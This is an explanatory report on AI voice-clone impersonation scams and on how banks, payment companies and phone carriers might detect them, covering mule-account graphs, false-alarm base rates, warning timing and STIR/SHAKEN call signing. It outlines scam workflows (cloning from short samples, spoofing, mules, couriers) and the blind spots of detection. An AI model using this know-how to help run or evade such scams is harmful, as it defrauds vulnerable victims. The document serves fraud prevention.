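# Catching AI voice-clone scams through banks, payment companies and phone carriers

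## How voice-clone scams work and what each company can see

A voice-clone scam is a fraud in which a caller uses artificial intelligence to sound like a particular person, most often a relative, an employer or an official, and gets the victim to send money. Voice-cloning software takes a recording of a person and produces new speech that sounds like them. Callers used the same kind of fraud long before this software existed, for example by posing as a grandson in jail. Both versions are impersonation scams, in which the criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts or obeys.

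A voice-clone scam is also an authorized payment scam: the scammer tricks the victim into making the payment rather than stealing from the account. This affects who bears the loss and makes the fraud hard for a bank to notice. The use of a stolen password tends to show up as a login from an unfamiliar device or country, but in a voice-clone scam the real customer requests the payment, often from their usual phone and with the correct password.

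Each scam passes through several intermediaries, companies that handle part of the scam without taking part in it. A phone carrier or messaging app brings the call to the victim, a bank releases the money, and a payment processor or second bank may pass it on. An intermediary is a chokepoint if many scams must pass through it and it is able to stop them. Whether a company can act as a chokepoint depends first on how much of the scam it can see.

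### From the voice sample to the cash

To use a voice clone, a scammer needs a sample of a person's voice, that person's name, and the phone number of someone who would pay to help or obey that person. Social media profiles can reveal all three. Leaked customer records add ages and addresses, and a company's website may name its finance director. Software can collect and match this material for many households, so choosing targets takes little human work.

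A scammer can clone a voice from a short recording, such as a holiday video or a voicemail greeting. Moran (2026), in *The phone call that sounds exactly like your grandchild*, reports a 2023 finding that three seconds of audio are enough. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on whether voices identify people, also describes recent systems as needing only a short reference recording. The software has already learned from many other speakers how voices differ, so it uses the recording only to place the new voice among them. Speech synthesis turns typed text into speech in the target voice, which suits messages prepared beforehand. Voice conversion changes the scammer's own speech into the target voice, which allows a live conversation if the software runs fast enough.

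Scammers can use an internet telephone service to dial many numbers from one computer. They may also use spoofing, making the call display a number they have no right to use. Some scammers call through a messaging app, so the phone carrier handles only a stream of data. The cloned voice may need to speak just a few lines. A sobbing "grandson" can hand the phone to a "lawyer", whose voice needs no cloning because the family has never heard it.

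The story has to be urgent and keep the victim from checking it. Scammers tell families about an arrest, car crash or kidnapping, and they tell companies about a confidential purchase. A California mother lost $5,400 in a five-hour kidnapping hoax, according to WTKG's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026). Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion and says a familiar voice lowers people's defenses. The voice doesn't have to be a family member's. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported on scammers who imitated a specific sheriff. Keeping a frightened person on the line for hours has traditionally taken a skilled human caller, but current speech models can also hold a conversation, so a gang could automate this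 part.

Next the caller tells the victim how to pay, and the gang needs to receive the money without being traced. For a bank transfer, it uses a mule account, which receives stolen money and passes it on, and is often in someone else's name. Some mules knowingly rent out their accounts, while others are victims themselves. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an older person in Missouri who wired over $1.3 million for a property after a fraudulent email, with no cloned voice involved. The receiving account belonged to a victim of a different scam, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

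Scammers who want cash need a courier to collect it. In December 2026, police in Oklahoma City set up a sting and arrested a man who came to collect a packet of counterfeit bills. The elderly victim had already lost $25,000. Focal News' *Oklahoma City Police Arrest Suspect in $25,000 'Grandparent Scam' Targeting Elderly Victim* also reports that scammers sometimes send rideshare drivers who don't know what they are carrying. In Greece, *Η νέα πιο επικίνδυνη τηλεφωνική απάτη* (ΝΙΑΚΑΡΗ, 2026) reports that police caught two people in the act with 30,000 euros, in a scam that used a relative's cloned voice.

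In the last step, the cash-out, the gang turns the money into something it can keep: cash from an ATM, cryptocurrency, or a balance in a country where recovery is slow. Software can split and forward a transfer within minutes. AI has made the early steps of the scam much cheaper, but it has changed the later ones far less because people still have to open or rent every mule account and collect envelopes of cash at victims' doors.

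Gangs also target many victims. In November 2025, a San Diego task force led arrests and searches against an international network that preyed on older people. The FBI used complaints to identify over 500 of its suspected or confirmed American victims, with losses of more than $40 million.

### Three test cases

The three cases below are invented, but each resembles real ones. They differ mainly in how the money travels.

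In Case A, a grandparent answers the phone and hears a clone of their grandson's voice say that he has caused an accident. A supposed lawyer then asks for bail money and asks the grandparent not to tell anyone. The grandparent withdraws $9,000 at a bank branch and hands the cash to a courier at the front door. The Oklahoma City case was similar, although Focal News does not mention AI there.

In Case B, a parent hears a clone of their daughter's voice crying, and then a man who says he is holding her. The parent stays on the line, opens a banking app and makes an instant transfer to a mule account. Other victims, who use different banks and don't know about one another, are paying into the same account.

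In Case C, a finance clerk gets a call from someone using a clone of a director's voice. The caller says that a deal must close today and that the usual second signature can wait. The clerk wires $400,000 to a company account abroad. This is a form of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a business contact or take over their account to redirect a payment. Despite the name, the FBI notes that criminals can also use voice cloning to request the wire.

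### Who sees what

No company in these cases sees both the call and the whole path of the money. The table shows what each one normally has in its own systems.

| Company | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Phone carrier | Call records: the numbers, the time and length of the call, and the network that handed it over | What the callers said; any payment; who spoke to whom inside a messaging app |
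| Victim's bank | The customer's age and habits; the amount; the receiving account or the cash withdrawal; what the customer tells a teller | The call behind the payment; where cash goes; payments to the same account from other banks |
| Receiving bank | The mule account's owner and age; money arriving from many senders; how fast it leaves | Why each sender paid; what is normal for that sender; anything at all when the victim pays in cash |
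| Payment processor | Payments from many banks to one account, if they run over its network | Cash; payments on other networks; the call |
| Messaging app | Which accounts were in contact, when, and often on which devices; complaints from users | The words of an encrypted call; ordinary phone calls; payments made outside the app |

A call may pass through several phone carriers. The scammer's carrier should know who its customer is, but the victim's carrier may know only which network delivered the call and what number came with it.

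Case A leaves the least evidence. The carrier has a record of one call to a private number, and the bank has a record of one withdrawal. Neither is unusual on its own, since grandparents do take long calls and withdraw cash. The receiving bank and the payment processor have no records to check. If the courier came by rideshare, the rideshare company has a record of the trip but no reason to connect it with fraud.

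Case B leaves much more evidence, most of it at the receiving end. The parent's bank sees one payment to a new recipient. The receiving bank can see money arrive from strangers and leave immediately, and the processor may see the same pattern across several sending banks. In the Missouri case, investigators had the receiving account frozen and learned that wires from other victims had also come into it. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which had the earlier warning, asked the Oregon bank to confirm the wire instructions, and the Oregon bank recalled the money, according to the FBI. The receiving bank could act without knowing how the criminals had deceived anyone, but it needed the first victim's complaint.

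In Case C, the sum is large enough for a bank to ask questions, but the clerk is authorized to send it and companies wire similar amounts every day. The bank that could recognize the receiving account is in another country. If the gang opened that account for this one theft, it has no history of fraud that could expose it.

### What the FBI and FTC figures measure

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. Cloned voices account for a small part of the AI-related losses. Investment fraud makes up $632 million, and business email compromise about $30 million. The FBI attributes just over $5 million, or roughly half of one percent of the AI-related total, to "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one in trouble.

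| Kind of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion |
| Confidence and romance, including distress calls | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million |
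| All kinds, including those not listed | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion |

People over 60 filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints, about a seventh of the total, and reported $352 million of the losses, about two fifths. There were only 135 business complaints, but their average loss was around $224,000. The loss in Case C was above that average but in the same range. Except for distress calls, the figures do not separate cloned voices from AI-written emails or fake videos.

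The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a broader count that includes complaints passed on by the FBI, so adding the two would count some complaints twice. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion. Imposter scams drew over a million reports, more than any other kind of fraud, and accounted for $3.5 billion of the losses. Reported losses to imposter scams have nearly tripled since 2020 (FTC, 2026). Voice-clone scams are one type of imposter scam, but these figures don't show how many of the callers used AI.

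### Why victims cannot tell, and what that does to the count

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it mentions artificial intelligence, so it counts a cloned voice only if the victim suspects one. Listening tests suggest that many victims will not. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

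*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people in conditions closer to those of a scam. Participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some in human voices and some in synthetic ones, and on average did worse than chance at telling them apart. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, all of which current systems imitate, and often mistook human voices for synthetic ones.

Human accuracy at detecting voice deepfakes varies considerably between studies, though *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) finds that a large share of them put it between 60% and 80%. It also cites an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly identified the clone in only 37% of cases. That result is the most relevant to families, because it gives no evidence that knowing a speaker helps the listener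 recognize a clone. People in an experiment also know that some of the voices are fake, while a parent who hears a daughter scream over the phone has no such warning. The parent will rarely have a recording that a synthetic-speech detector could examine afterwards.

The FBI argues that victims don't notice when scammers use AI, citing the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in investment losses overall. This is weak evidence, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers used no AI. The listening tests are better evidence for the claim.

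Many victims also never complain to the authorities. The FTC cites a 2021 study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that takes consumer complaints. It is unclear how much to correct for this. Older adults reported $3 billion in losses to the FTC for 2025. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) gives the agency's estimates of the true cost, which range from $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion depending on the method.

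Some errors inflate the figures instead. A victim may blame AI when the caller was a human mimic on a bad line. The label would also fit a complaint about a fake AI trading program, even if the scammer used no AI, which could inflate the investment figure in particular. For distress calls, the omissions probably outweigh these errors, so the $5 million figure is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

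The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated losses from online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion for 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times what the FBI recorded. Such estimates scale up reported losses, so they carry over any mistakes in how victims labeled those losses.

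Surveys by security vendors are even weaker evidence that cloned calls are common. They may show how worried people are, but they can't measure how many calls used a clone. A survey that asks whether you or someone you know has received one will count a single incident again for every friend who heard about it. The answers also depend on people recognizing a clone by ear, which they can't do reliably. A call that the respondent hung up on can count as much as one that emptied an account. The vendors that publish these results also sell protection against the calls.

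### How victims pay

Fraud victims lost the most money through bank transfers in 2025, followed by cryptocurrency, according to the FTC. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the American association for older people, puts combined losses from the two at over $4 billion. Losses through credit cards and payment apps, which victims named more often, came to $736.9 million. Bank transfers and payments also led in 2024, at $2.09 billion, Payments Dive reported. These totals cover every type of fraud, and investment scams account for a large share of them.

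In family impersonation scams, by contrast, gift cards were still the payment method victims named most often in the FTC's report on 2023. The victim buys the cards in a shop and reads the numbers out over the phone, and the scammers can then spend or resell the balance.

Cryptocurrency kiosks, often in grocery or liquor stores, take banknotes and send cryptocurrency to an address the customer enters. The FBI received 13,460 complaints about them in 2025, with losses of $389 million, up 58% in a year. People over 60 lost two thirds of that money. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* describes a case in which a man claiming to be a sheriff's sergeant told a 55-year-old woman that she had missed a jury trial and faced two warrants. She withdrew money at her bank and fed it into a bitcoin machine before she realized it was a scam.

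Cash handed over in person is harder to measure. The closest figure is for what the FBI calls gold courier scams, in which a courier collects valuables from the victim's home. These accounted for about 725 complaints and $311.8 million in losses, or about $430,000 per complaint. That is far more than the $9,000 in Case A, but people who lose smaller sums may be less likely to report them. With a courier or a kiosk, the victim's bank sees a customer withdrawing money, and there is no receiving bank to notice that the same gang has done this before.

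## Linking victims: repeated traces, false alarms and time

Linking victims means recognizing that separate incidents share a trace, such as a phone number, a receiving account or a device. In Case B, the parent's bank sees an ordinary transfer to a new recipient. If a customer of another bank reported the same receiving account that morning, the transfer warrants at least a phone call, even though the parent and the amount are the same.

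Banks more commonly use software that scores each payment by how much its amount, recipient and time of day differ from what is normal for the customer. Such a score can flag a scam without an earlier victim. But honest customers often make unusual payments too, such as buying a car, paying a roofer or lending money to relatives. A link to a reported account is evidence about the recipient, so it doesn't depend on how unusual the payment is for the sender.

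Linking victims also differs from detecting a fake voice. A voice detector can at best show that a computer produced the speech, and it would miss a scam by a human mimic. Some newer software checks calls for signs of a scam instead. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that scores a call after 10 seconds of audio and updates the score every two seconds. In the English test, the model scored a scam call above an honest one more than 99% of the time. Software like this could warn a first victim during the call. However, it needs access to the audio, and half of the 320 test calls were scams, a much higher share than in real phone traffic.

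### The argument for chokepoints

The argument for stopping voice-clone scams at chokepoints has five premises, and it works only for scams in which all of them hold.

1. The scam passes an intermediary that is able to act. This is false if the victim already has the cash at home, or if the only company that could recognize the gang is a foreign bank that ignores warnings.
2. Scams on different victims share a trace that the intermediary can see. This is false if the gang changes its numbers and accounts for every victim. It is also false if a trace repeats but each company sees it only once.
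3. Someone recognizes the trace before the money is gone. Instant payments and late complaints both count against this.
4. Flags are right often enough to act on. A bank can't stop a hundred honest payments for every scam it catches, at least not for long.
5. Acting prevents the loss. This is false if a frightened customer insists on paying, or if the caller responds to a blocked transfer by sending the victim out to buy gift cards.

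If each of the five premises held for 80% of the scams that satisfied the ones before it, the whole chain would work for about a third of scams (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises about speed and accuracy are also in tension, because a bank that waits for a second or third complaint has better evidence but gives the gang more time.

The Missouri and Oregon wires met all five conditions, but they were sent a month apart. A bank won't have that long to react to a gang that moves money within minutes.

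### Which traces repeat

A gang tends to reuse whatever is expensive or slow to replace. *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, describes call centers in the Dominican Republic that took more than $5 million from over 400 Americans, whose average age was 84. An "opener" called posing as a grandchild who had been in an accident, and a "closer" then called posing as the grandchild's lawyer. Runners in the United States sent rideshare drivers, who knew nothing of the fraud, to collect packages of cash from the victims' homes. The openers were employees who spoke English, and the office does not mention voice cloning, but a clone would change only the opener's part.

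Many parts of the scam repeated from one victim to the next. The Justice Department alleges that managers gave the callers scripts. Runners deposited cash in bank accounts that a money launderer had supplied under the names of purported businesses. St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported that rideshare accounts connected to one alleged runner in Missouri collected at least $350,000. In a separate case against Dominican call centers, the Justice Department charged five people who had allegedly worked as couriers in New Jersey, New York and elsewhere.

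Uber's security team, rather than a bank or phone carrier, noticed the Massachusetts scheme and flagged it to the FBI, according to CBS News' *Uber drivers help end scam*. A few accounts that keep sending drivers to collect packages from private houses could stand out, even though a single trip would not. The case is good evidence that a trace can link victims even when they pay in cash, but weaker evidence that linking them prevents losses. Uber said it kept monitoring the suspects during the investigation to limit further harm, but the gang still had hundreds of victims, and the US attorney did not expect most of them to get their money back.

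Phone numbers can be unreliable for linking victims. A gang that spoofs can display a new number on every call, and the displayed number may belong to a stranger who then gets the blame. The gang's own account with an internet telephone service changes less often, but only that service can see it. Device identifiers are more useful to banks, because a gang member who manages ten mule accounts from one phone leaves the same identifier in the login records of all ten. Gangs also reuse scripts, but a company can compare them only if it hears the calls or reads what victims wrote afterwards. A gang can also use a language model to reword a script for each victim while keeping the plot.

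The cloned voice usually doesn't repeat, because each victim hears a different relative. A database of voices from reported scams would mostly contain the voices of the relatives being imitated, and a carrier that blocked those voices would also block the real relatives' calls. But a gang that clones a sheriff's voice can use it on victims across the county. The "lawyer" in Case A could also have the same voice in every call, since it doesn't have to match anyone the family knows.

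### How a graph brings out a cluster

Investigators can combine such traces in a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). The nodes can be accounts, phones, addresses and devices, and an edge joins an account to each phone, address or device used with it. Suppose a victim reports account 1. Login records show that the phone used to log in to account 1 was also used for account 2, and account 2 has the same contact number as account 3, which is in another name and another city. By following the edges, the bank can identify accounts 2 and 3 for examination even though nobody has complained about them.

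Companies used this method against other frauds before voice cloning became common. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a company that paid a bonus to customers who brought in ten new accounts. Some of the winners then sent their credits to a single account. To find the accounts that fraudsters controlled, the researchers joined records of bonuses, referrals and the devices behind each phone number. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2020) compared three graphs of accounts at Alipay, a Chinese payment service, which linked accounts that shared a device, accounts that exchanged money, and friends. The researchers chose the device graph for their fraud detector because they wanted a graph in which fraudulent accounts sit close together and have differently shaped connections from honest ones. For example, a family might log in to four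 accounts on one tablet but is unlikely to log in to forty.

Some shared details are almost no evidence that two cases are linked. Millions of customers pay the same electricity company, and thousands live in one postal code. The software must give little weight to links through such common details, or it will connect many unrelated people.

The most detailed recent test on real accounts comes from India. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) used five years of retail banking records with about 94,000 usable accounts, 2,488 of which investigators had confirmed as mules. Its graph has nodes for accounts, customers, transactions, branches, addresses, postal codes and counterparties (the other parties to payments). Each node starts with a list of numbers that summarizes its own data, then combines it with its neighbors' lists in each of three rounds.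 After the third round, an account's list reflects other accounts at the same address and payments that other customers exchanged with the same counterparties. A final step turns the list into a probability that the account is a mule.

The researchers hid all data from the final day before investigators flagged a mule, and everything after that, so that the model could not learn from the investigation. Among 14,110 accounts not used in training, the model found 337 of the 373 mules (90%). It also wrongly flagged 68 honest accounts, so 83% of its flags were correct. Three conventional models, which used summaries of each account's own history but not its connections, found between 222 and 236 of the mules.

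Ahmad and Deodhar give a reason to doubt that the connections explain the whole difference. When they let the graph model sample more of each account's surroundings, its performance improved by about as much as the entire gap between it and the conventional models. The conventional models were also better at the top of the list. One of them had 99 real mules among its 100 most suspicious accounts, against 92 for the graph model, so a bank that can investigate only a hundred accounts might do better without the graph. The graph model did better over the top 500 accounts, of which 68% were mules, against 56% for the conventional models.

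The confirmed cases also leave out any fraud that investigators missed. The model treats every account as honest unless investigators confirmed it as fraudulent, so if they never found a ring of mules, the model learns that such rings are normal. The test can't reveal this error because its answer key comes from the same investigators' findings.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mule detector in live use at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The bank's older rules produced 211 alerts a month, of which analysts confirmed 61% as mules. The detector produced 302 a month and they confirmed 89%, which raised the number of confirmed mules from roughly 130 to 270 a month. In earlier tests, the detector missed about one in five mules. Those tests covered only cases that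 analysts had reviewed, so the share it misses among all customers could be much higher.

OCBC's result is better evidence for detecting mules than for linking victims. Some of the model's 280 inputs describe a customer's connections, such as those to people named in suspicious transaction reports, but the most influential were the customer's age, how many accounts they had and how recently they had opened one. The model flagged older customers more often, which may be unfair.

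Case B requires linking accounts at different banks, which neither study does. *Project Hertha*, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, linked them using artificial data. The data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks, with 2,000 money-laundering schemes hidden among 308 million transactions. Each method could flag 1% of the accounts, which was also the share involved in crime. Banks working alone found 44% of the criminal accounts. The operator of the payment system, which saw payments between all the banks but knew almost nothing about the customers, found 39%. Banks that added the operator's scores to their own models found 49%.

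Analysis across banks found about 12% more criminal accounts than the banks found alone, but about half of the flags were still wrong. The improvement was 26% for kinds of schemes that were not in the models' training data. It was greatest for schemes that used many accounts at many banks, and much smaller for schemes that used few accounts or mixed cash with transfers. Experts designed these artificial crimes, so the percentages may not carry over to real gangs. The ordering still makes sense, because a gang that uses more accounts on one network leaves more to connect.

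### Why rare scams produce so many false alarms

A system's detection rate is the share of all scams that it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be scams. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common scams are among everything the system checks. Scams are often far more common in tests than in reality. In the Indian test, 2.6% of the accounts were mules, so a model that cleared every account would have been 97.4% accurate. The tested model's precision was 83%. If only one account in a thousand were a mule, the same error rates would reduce its precision to about 15%, with about five honest accounts flagged for every mule flagged.

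Payments make the problem worse. In a hypothetical country with 10 million payments a day, 500 are scams. A fraud model that catches 70% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments would produce 350 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. OCBC's team of three analysts handles 100 cases a week, so it would need almost ten years to review one day's flags.

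A second signal can help, such as evidence that the customer is in the middle of a long phone call, which some live systems can already check. Suppose the second signal is present in 60% of scams and 1% of honest payments. If the bank acts only when both signals are present, it keeps 210 of the 350 correct flags (60%) and 500 of the 50,000 false ones (1%), so about 30% of the remaining flags are correct.

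The bank can then also require a link to a reported account. Suppose 30% of scams and one in 10,000 honest payments have such a link. This leaves 63 correct flags a day and 0.05 false ones, or one false flag every 20 days. The bank could block these payments with little hesitation, but it would miss 437 of the day's 500 scams.

| What the bank requires before it acts | Scams caught | Honest payments flagged | Precision | Detection rate |
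|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 350 | about 50,000 | 0.7% | 70% |
| Model and second signal | 210 | 500 | 30% | 42% |
| Link to a reported account | 150 | 1,000 | 13% | 30% |
| Model and link | 105 | 5 | 95% | 21% |
| All three | 63 | 0.05 | over 99% | 13% |

In the table, the link alone flags 1,000 honest payments to catch 150 scams, so it is not strong enough by itself. Combined with the model, it is very strong. Adding the second signal then does more harm than good, because it removes five false flags but misses 42 more scams. A sensible bank would block payments that have both the model's flag and a link, and use a milder response, such as a question on the screen, when the evidence is weaker.

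The odds that a random payment is a scam are about 1 to 20,000. Each signal multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of scams that have the signal divided by the share of honest payments that have it. The ratio is 140 for the model (0.70 / 0.005), 60 for the second signal and 3,000 for the link. The model alone raises the odds to only 140 to 20,000, or about 1 to 143.

This multiplication assumes that the signals are independent within each group. Among honest payments, a flag from the model must not make the other signals more likely, and the same must be true among scams. Real signals often violate this assumption. Suppose the second signal is an unusually large amount, and the model already uses the amount. Many of the honest payments it flags will then be large. If 20% of these flagged honest payments have the second signal instead of 1%, the bank gets 10,000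 false flags instead of 500, and its precision drops from 30% to about 2%.

Dependence between the signals can make scams easier or harder to catch. A careless gang may trigger all three signals and a careful one may trigger none, so the number of scams with all three could be anywhere from 0 to 150, even if the percentage that triggers each signal stays the same. False links also cluster. If someone wrongly reports a market trader's account, every customer who pays the trader that week is linked to a reported account.

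British figures suggest that the example is realistic. Customers made 5.55 billion transfers in 2025 through Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment network, according to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026). UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 486,050 of these as authorized payment scams, or about one in 11,400, compared with the example's base rate of one in 20,000.

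But most of those scams don't involve a fake relative or official. The largest group is purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. UK Finance counted about 50,600 payments to criminals who posed as the police, a bank or another organization. Even if all of them went through Faster Payments, they would make up about 91 in every 10 million payments. The model from the example would catch 64 of those 91 and still raise about 50,000 false alarms, or about 800 for each impersonation scam it caught. A bank is unlikely to build such a system for voice-clone scams alone. It would look for all payment scams together and catch voice-clone scams among them, without learning which ones used a cloned voice.

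### How soon a warning has to arrive

Even an accurate link between victims can't stop any payments if it comes after the last one. Suppose a mule account receives eight payments, one an hour from hour 0 to hour 7, each from a different victim. The first complaint comes at hour 4, and other banks can see the warning at hour 4.5. They can stop the payments at hours 5, 6 and 7, but the first five victims have lost their money unless some of it is still in the account. If the first complaint comes the next day, the warning is too late to stop any of the eight payments.

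How many payments banks can stop depends on how soon someone complains and how soon every sending bank then hears of it. Saving an hour on either lets banks stop one more payment. If the complaint came at hour 1, with the same half-hour delay, banks could stop six of the eight. If it came at hour 4 and other banks heard of it a day later, they could stop none. British banks have a shared system for passing on cases in real time. There is little room for anything slower, because Faster Payments normally arrive within seconds at any hour of the day.

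Victims often complain late or not at all. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covered 506 people in Britain who said they had recently fallen for an authorized payment scam. Of these, 56% had told their bank and 26% had told nobody. Most had lost less than £200, so they are not typical of families who pay a ransom. However, those who had lost over £1,000 were about as likely to have told their bank.

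Although many victims don't tell their bank, when several send money to the same mule account, at least one will probably report it eventually. If each of five victims independently has a 56% chance of telling their bank, the chance that none of them does is under 2%. The survey doesn't show how soon victims report, which is what matters most for the remaining victims. Victims of kidnapping hoaxes may report sooner than victims of most scams, because the parent learns the truth as soon as the daughter answers her phone.

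The receiving bank can act before anyone complains. It might freeze the account after the third payment from a stranger if the money left within minutes each time. In the example, this would happen at hour 2 and save five payments. The same rule would also catch people who collect money for a school trip and pass it straight on to the travel agent, so the bank would need further evidence about the account, such as its age or a shared device.

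No link can protect the first victim, because there is no earlier victim to link to. Linking victims through accounts can therefore save at most seven out of eight if a gang uses each account for eight victims, one out of two if it uses each account for two, and none if it uses a new account for every victim. This limit applies separately to each trace, such as an account or a telephone service. The first victim to pay into a new account may be the twentieth to get a call from the same telephone service, and a bank that knew about the calls could act on that first payment.

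Models trained on past scams can sometimes recognize a first victim without linking the case to others, because they look for payments or accounts that behave like earlier fraudulent ones, whether or not the same gang is behind them. In Project Hertha, a model using the payment system's data found 31% of the accounts in kinds of schemes that were missing from its training examples. When the researchers gave the software no past cases and had it look for unusual behavior instead, it found 5% of those accounts, and between 92% and 95% of all the accounts it flagged were innocent. Software seems to have little to learn from until someone falls for a scam and reports it.

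Scammers may take money from the same victim more than once. UK Finance counted about two payments for every case of impersonation, and the Dominican callers often phoned people again with a new story, such as a pregnant woman losing her baby in the crash. If a bank learns of the first payment in time, it can protect the customer from the next.

### The argument applied to the three cases

In Case A, the victim's bank can act, since a teller can ask the grandparent about the withdrawal or call the police, but it can't see any of the traces that repeat. The rideshare company, the gang's telephone service and the other victims have those. In the Dominican scheme, some of the cash later reached bank accounts, so a bank could have noticed a supposed business funded by cash deposits from runners, but only after the victims had paid. The victim's bank might have its best chance to make a link at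 the grandparent's second withdrawal, if a relative has reported the first.

Case B fits the argument best because several victims pay into the same account, a graph can show the pattern, and the banks involved can stop a transfer. Whether this helps the parent depends mostly on when they pay relative to the other victims. If they pay at hour 3 of the timing example, only the receiving bank could have stopped the payment, by noticing that earlier money had come in and gone out. If they pay at hour 6, their own bank has had a warning for an hour and a half. The parent may still insist on paying, with a man on the phone saying he is holding their daughter, but a bank that can name a specific earlier fraud can give a more convincing warning than a general one about scams.

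Case C has one victim, one payment and possibly a new account, so there may be nothing to link. Such payments are also extremely rare. UK Finance counted 252 in 2025 in scams that impersonated a chief executive or another senior manager, fewer than one a day. It notes, in connection with fake invoices, that businesses make large genuine payments more regularly, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot. The graph studies provide little evidence that linking would work here, because Project Hertha left out business accounts and the Indian data covers retail banking. The foreign bank might find that the new company shares an address or a device with accounts it has already closed. For the clerk's own bank, calling the director on a known number would be cheaper and more reliable than graph analysis.

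A gang that never reuses an account would defeat the simplest form of linking, in which banks check payments against a list of reported accounts. Such a gang would need many accounts, but the supply appears to be large. Ahmad and Deodhar cite an Indian government registry that has given banks the details of more than two million accounts that were the first to receive stolen money, and they describe such accounts as cheap to open and disposable. A gang with 500 victims, about as many as the network in the San Diego case had, would need 500 accounts. That would cost more than using 50, and each additional account holder might talk to the police or keep the money.

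Even if no two victims paid the same account, one person may run many of the gang's accounts from the same phone, or the accounts may all forward their money to the same place. A graph that includes devices and onward payments can reveal these links. It can show a shared device before an account receives its first payment, but it can show a shared destination only after the money has moved on. Finding that destination helps later victims only if the gang keeps sending money there.

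## Caller authentication and what a signed call proves

Scammers can spoof the number a call displays, which makes phone numbers unreliable for linking victims. US carriers counter spoofing with STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the caller's carrier signs the number and the recipient's carrier checks the signature. STIR is a set of protocols from an internet standards body, and SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for using them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires US carriers to use STIR/SHAKEN wherever their networks run on internet technology, with some exemptions.

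### How carriers sign and check a call

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a long proposal to tighten the system, describes the process. In outline, it works like this:

1. The caller's phone or software sends the call to the originating carrier, which puts it onto the network, together with the number to display.
2. The originating carrier chooses an attestation (A, B or C) according to what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use that number.
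3. The carrier's equipment puts the number, the attestation and the carrier's name into a token and signs it with a private key that only this carrier should hold. The token goes into the message that sets up the call.
4. The token travels with that message through any carriers in between.
5. The recipient's carrier looks up the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. If anyone has changed the number or the attestation along the way, the check fails.

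The recipient's carrier can then show the number as verified on the recipient's screen, pass the attestation to software that labels likely spam, or simply connect the call. It can also connect a call that has no token.

The system depends on who is allowed to sign. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions for signing, and 11 approved companies issue the digital certificates that tie a key to a carrier. Certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its authorization can't keep signing for long. A carrier may pay another company to run the signing software, but the carrier must choose the attestation itself and use its own certificate. Under this rule, which took effect on September 18, 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), the signature shows which carrier is responsible.

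### Levels A, B and C

The attestation depends on three conditions. The carrier must be responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based network. It must have a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and be able to identify them. It must also have verified that the customer is associated with the number shown.

| Level | What the carrier asserts | Typical call |
|---|---|---|
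| A (full) | All three conditions hold | A grandson calls from his own mobile number |
| B (partial) | It originated the call and can identify the customer, but has not verified the number | A business calls through one carrier and displays a number it got from another |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | A call enters the United States from a foreign carrier |

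A call at level B or C may still show the right number, but the carrier that signed it doesn't know enough to vouch for it.

### What the signature leaves out

People can easily overestimate what a signature proves by confusing three claims: that the number is genuine, that the caller is known, and that the caller is honest.

Only at level A does the carrier vouch for the caller's right to use the number. At both levels A and B, the carrier asserts that it can identify its customer. That customer may be a company with hundreds of employees or a reseller with customers of its own, so identifying it doesn't necessarily identify the person calling. The basic token doesn't contain a name, so the person answering the phone doesn't learn who the customer is.

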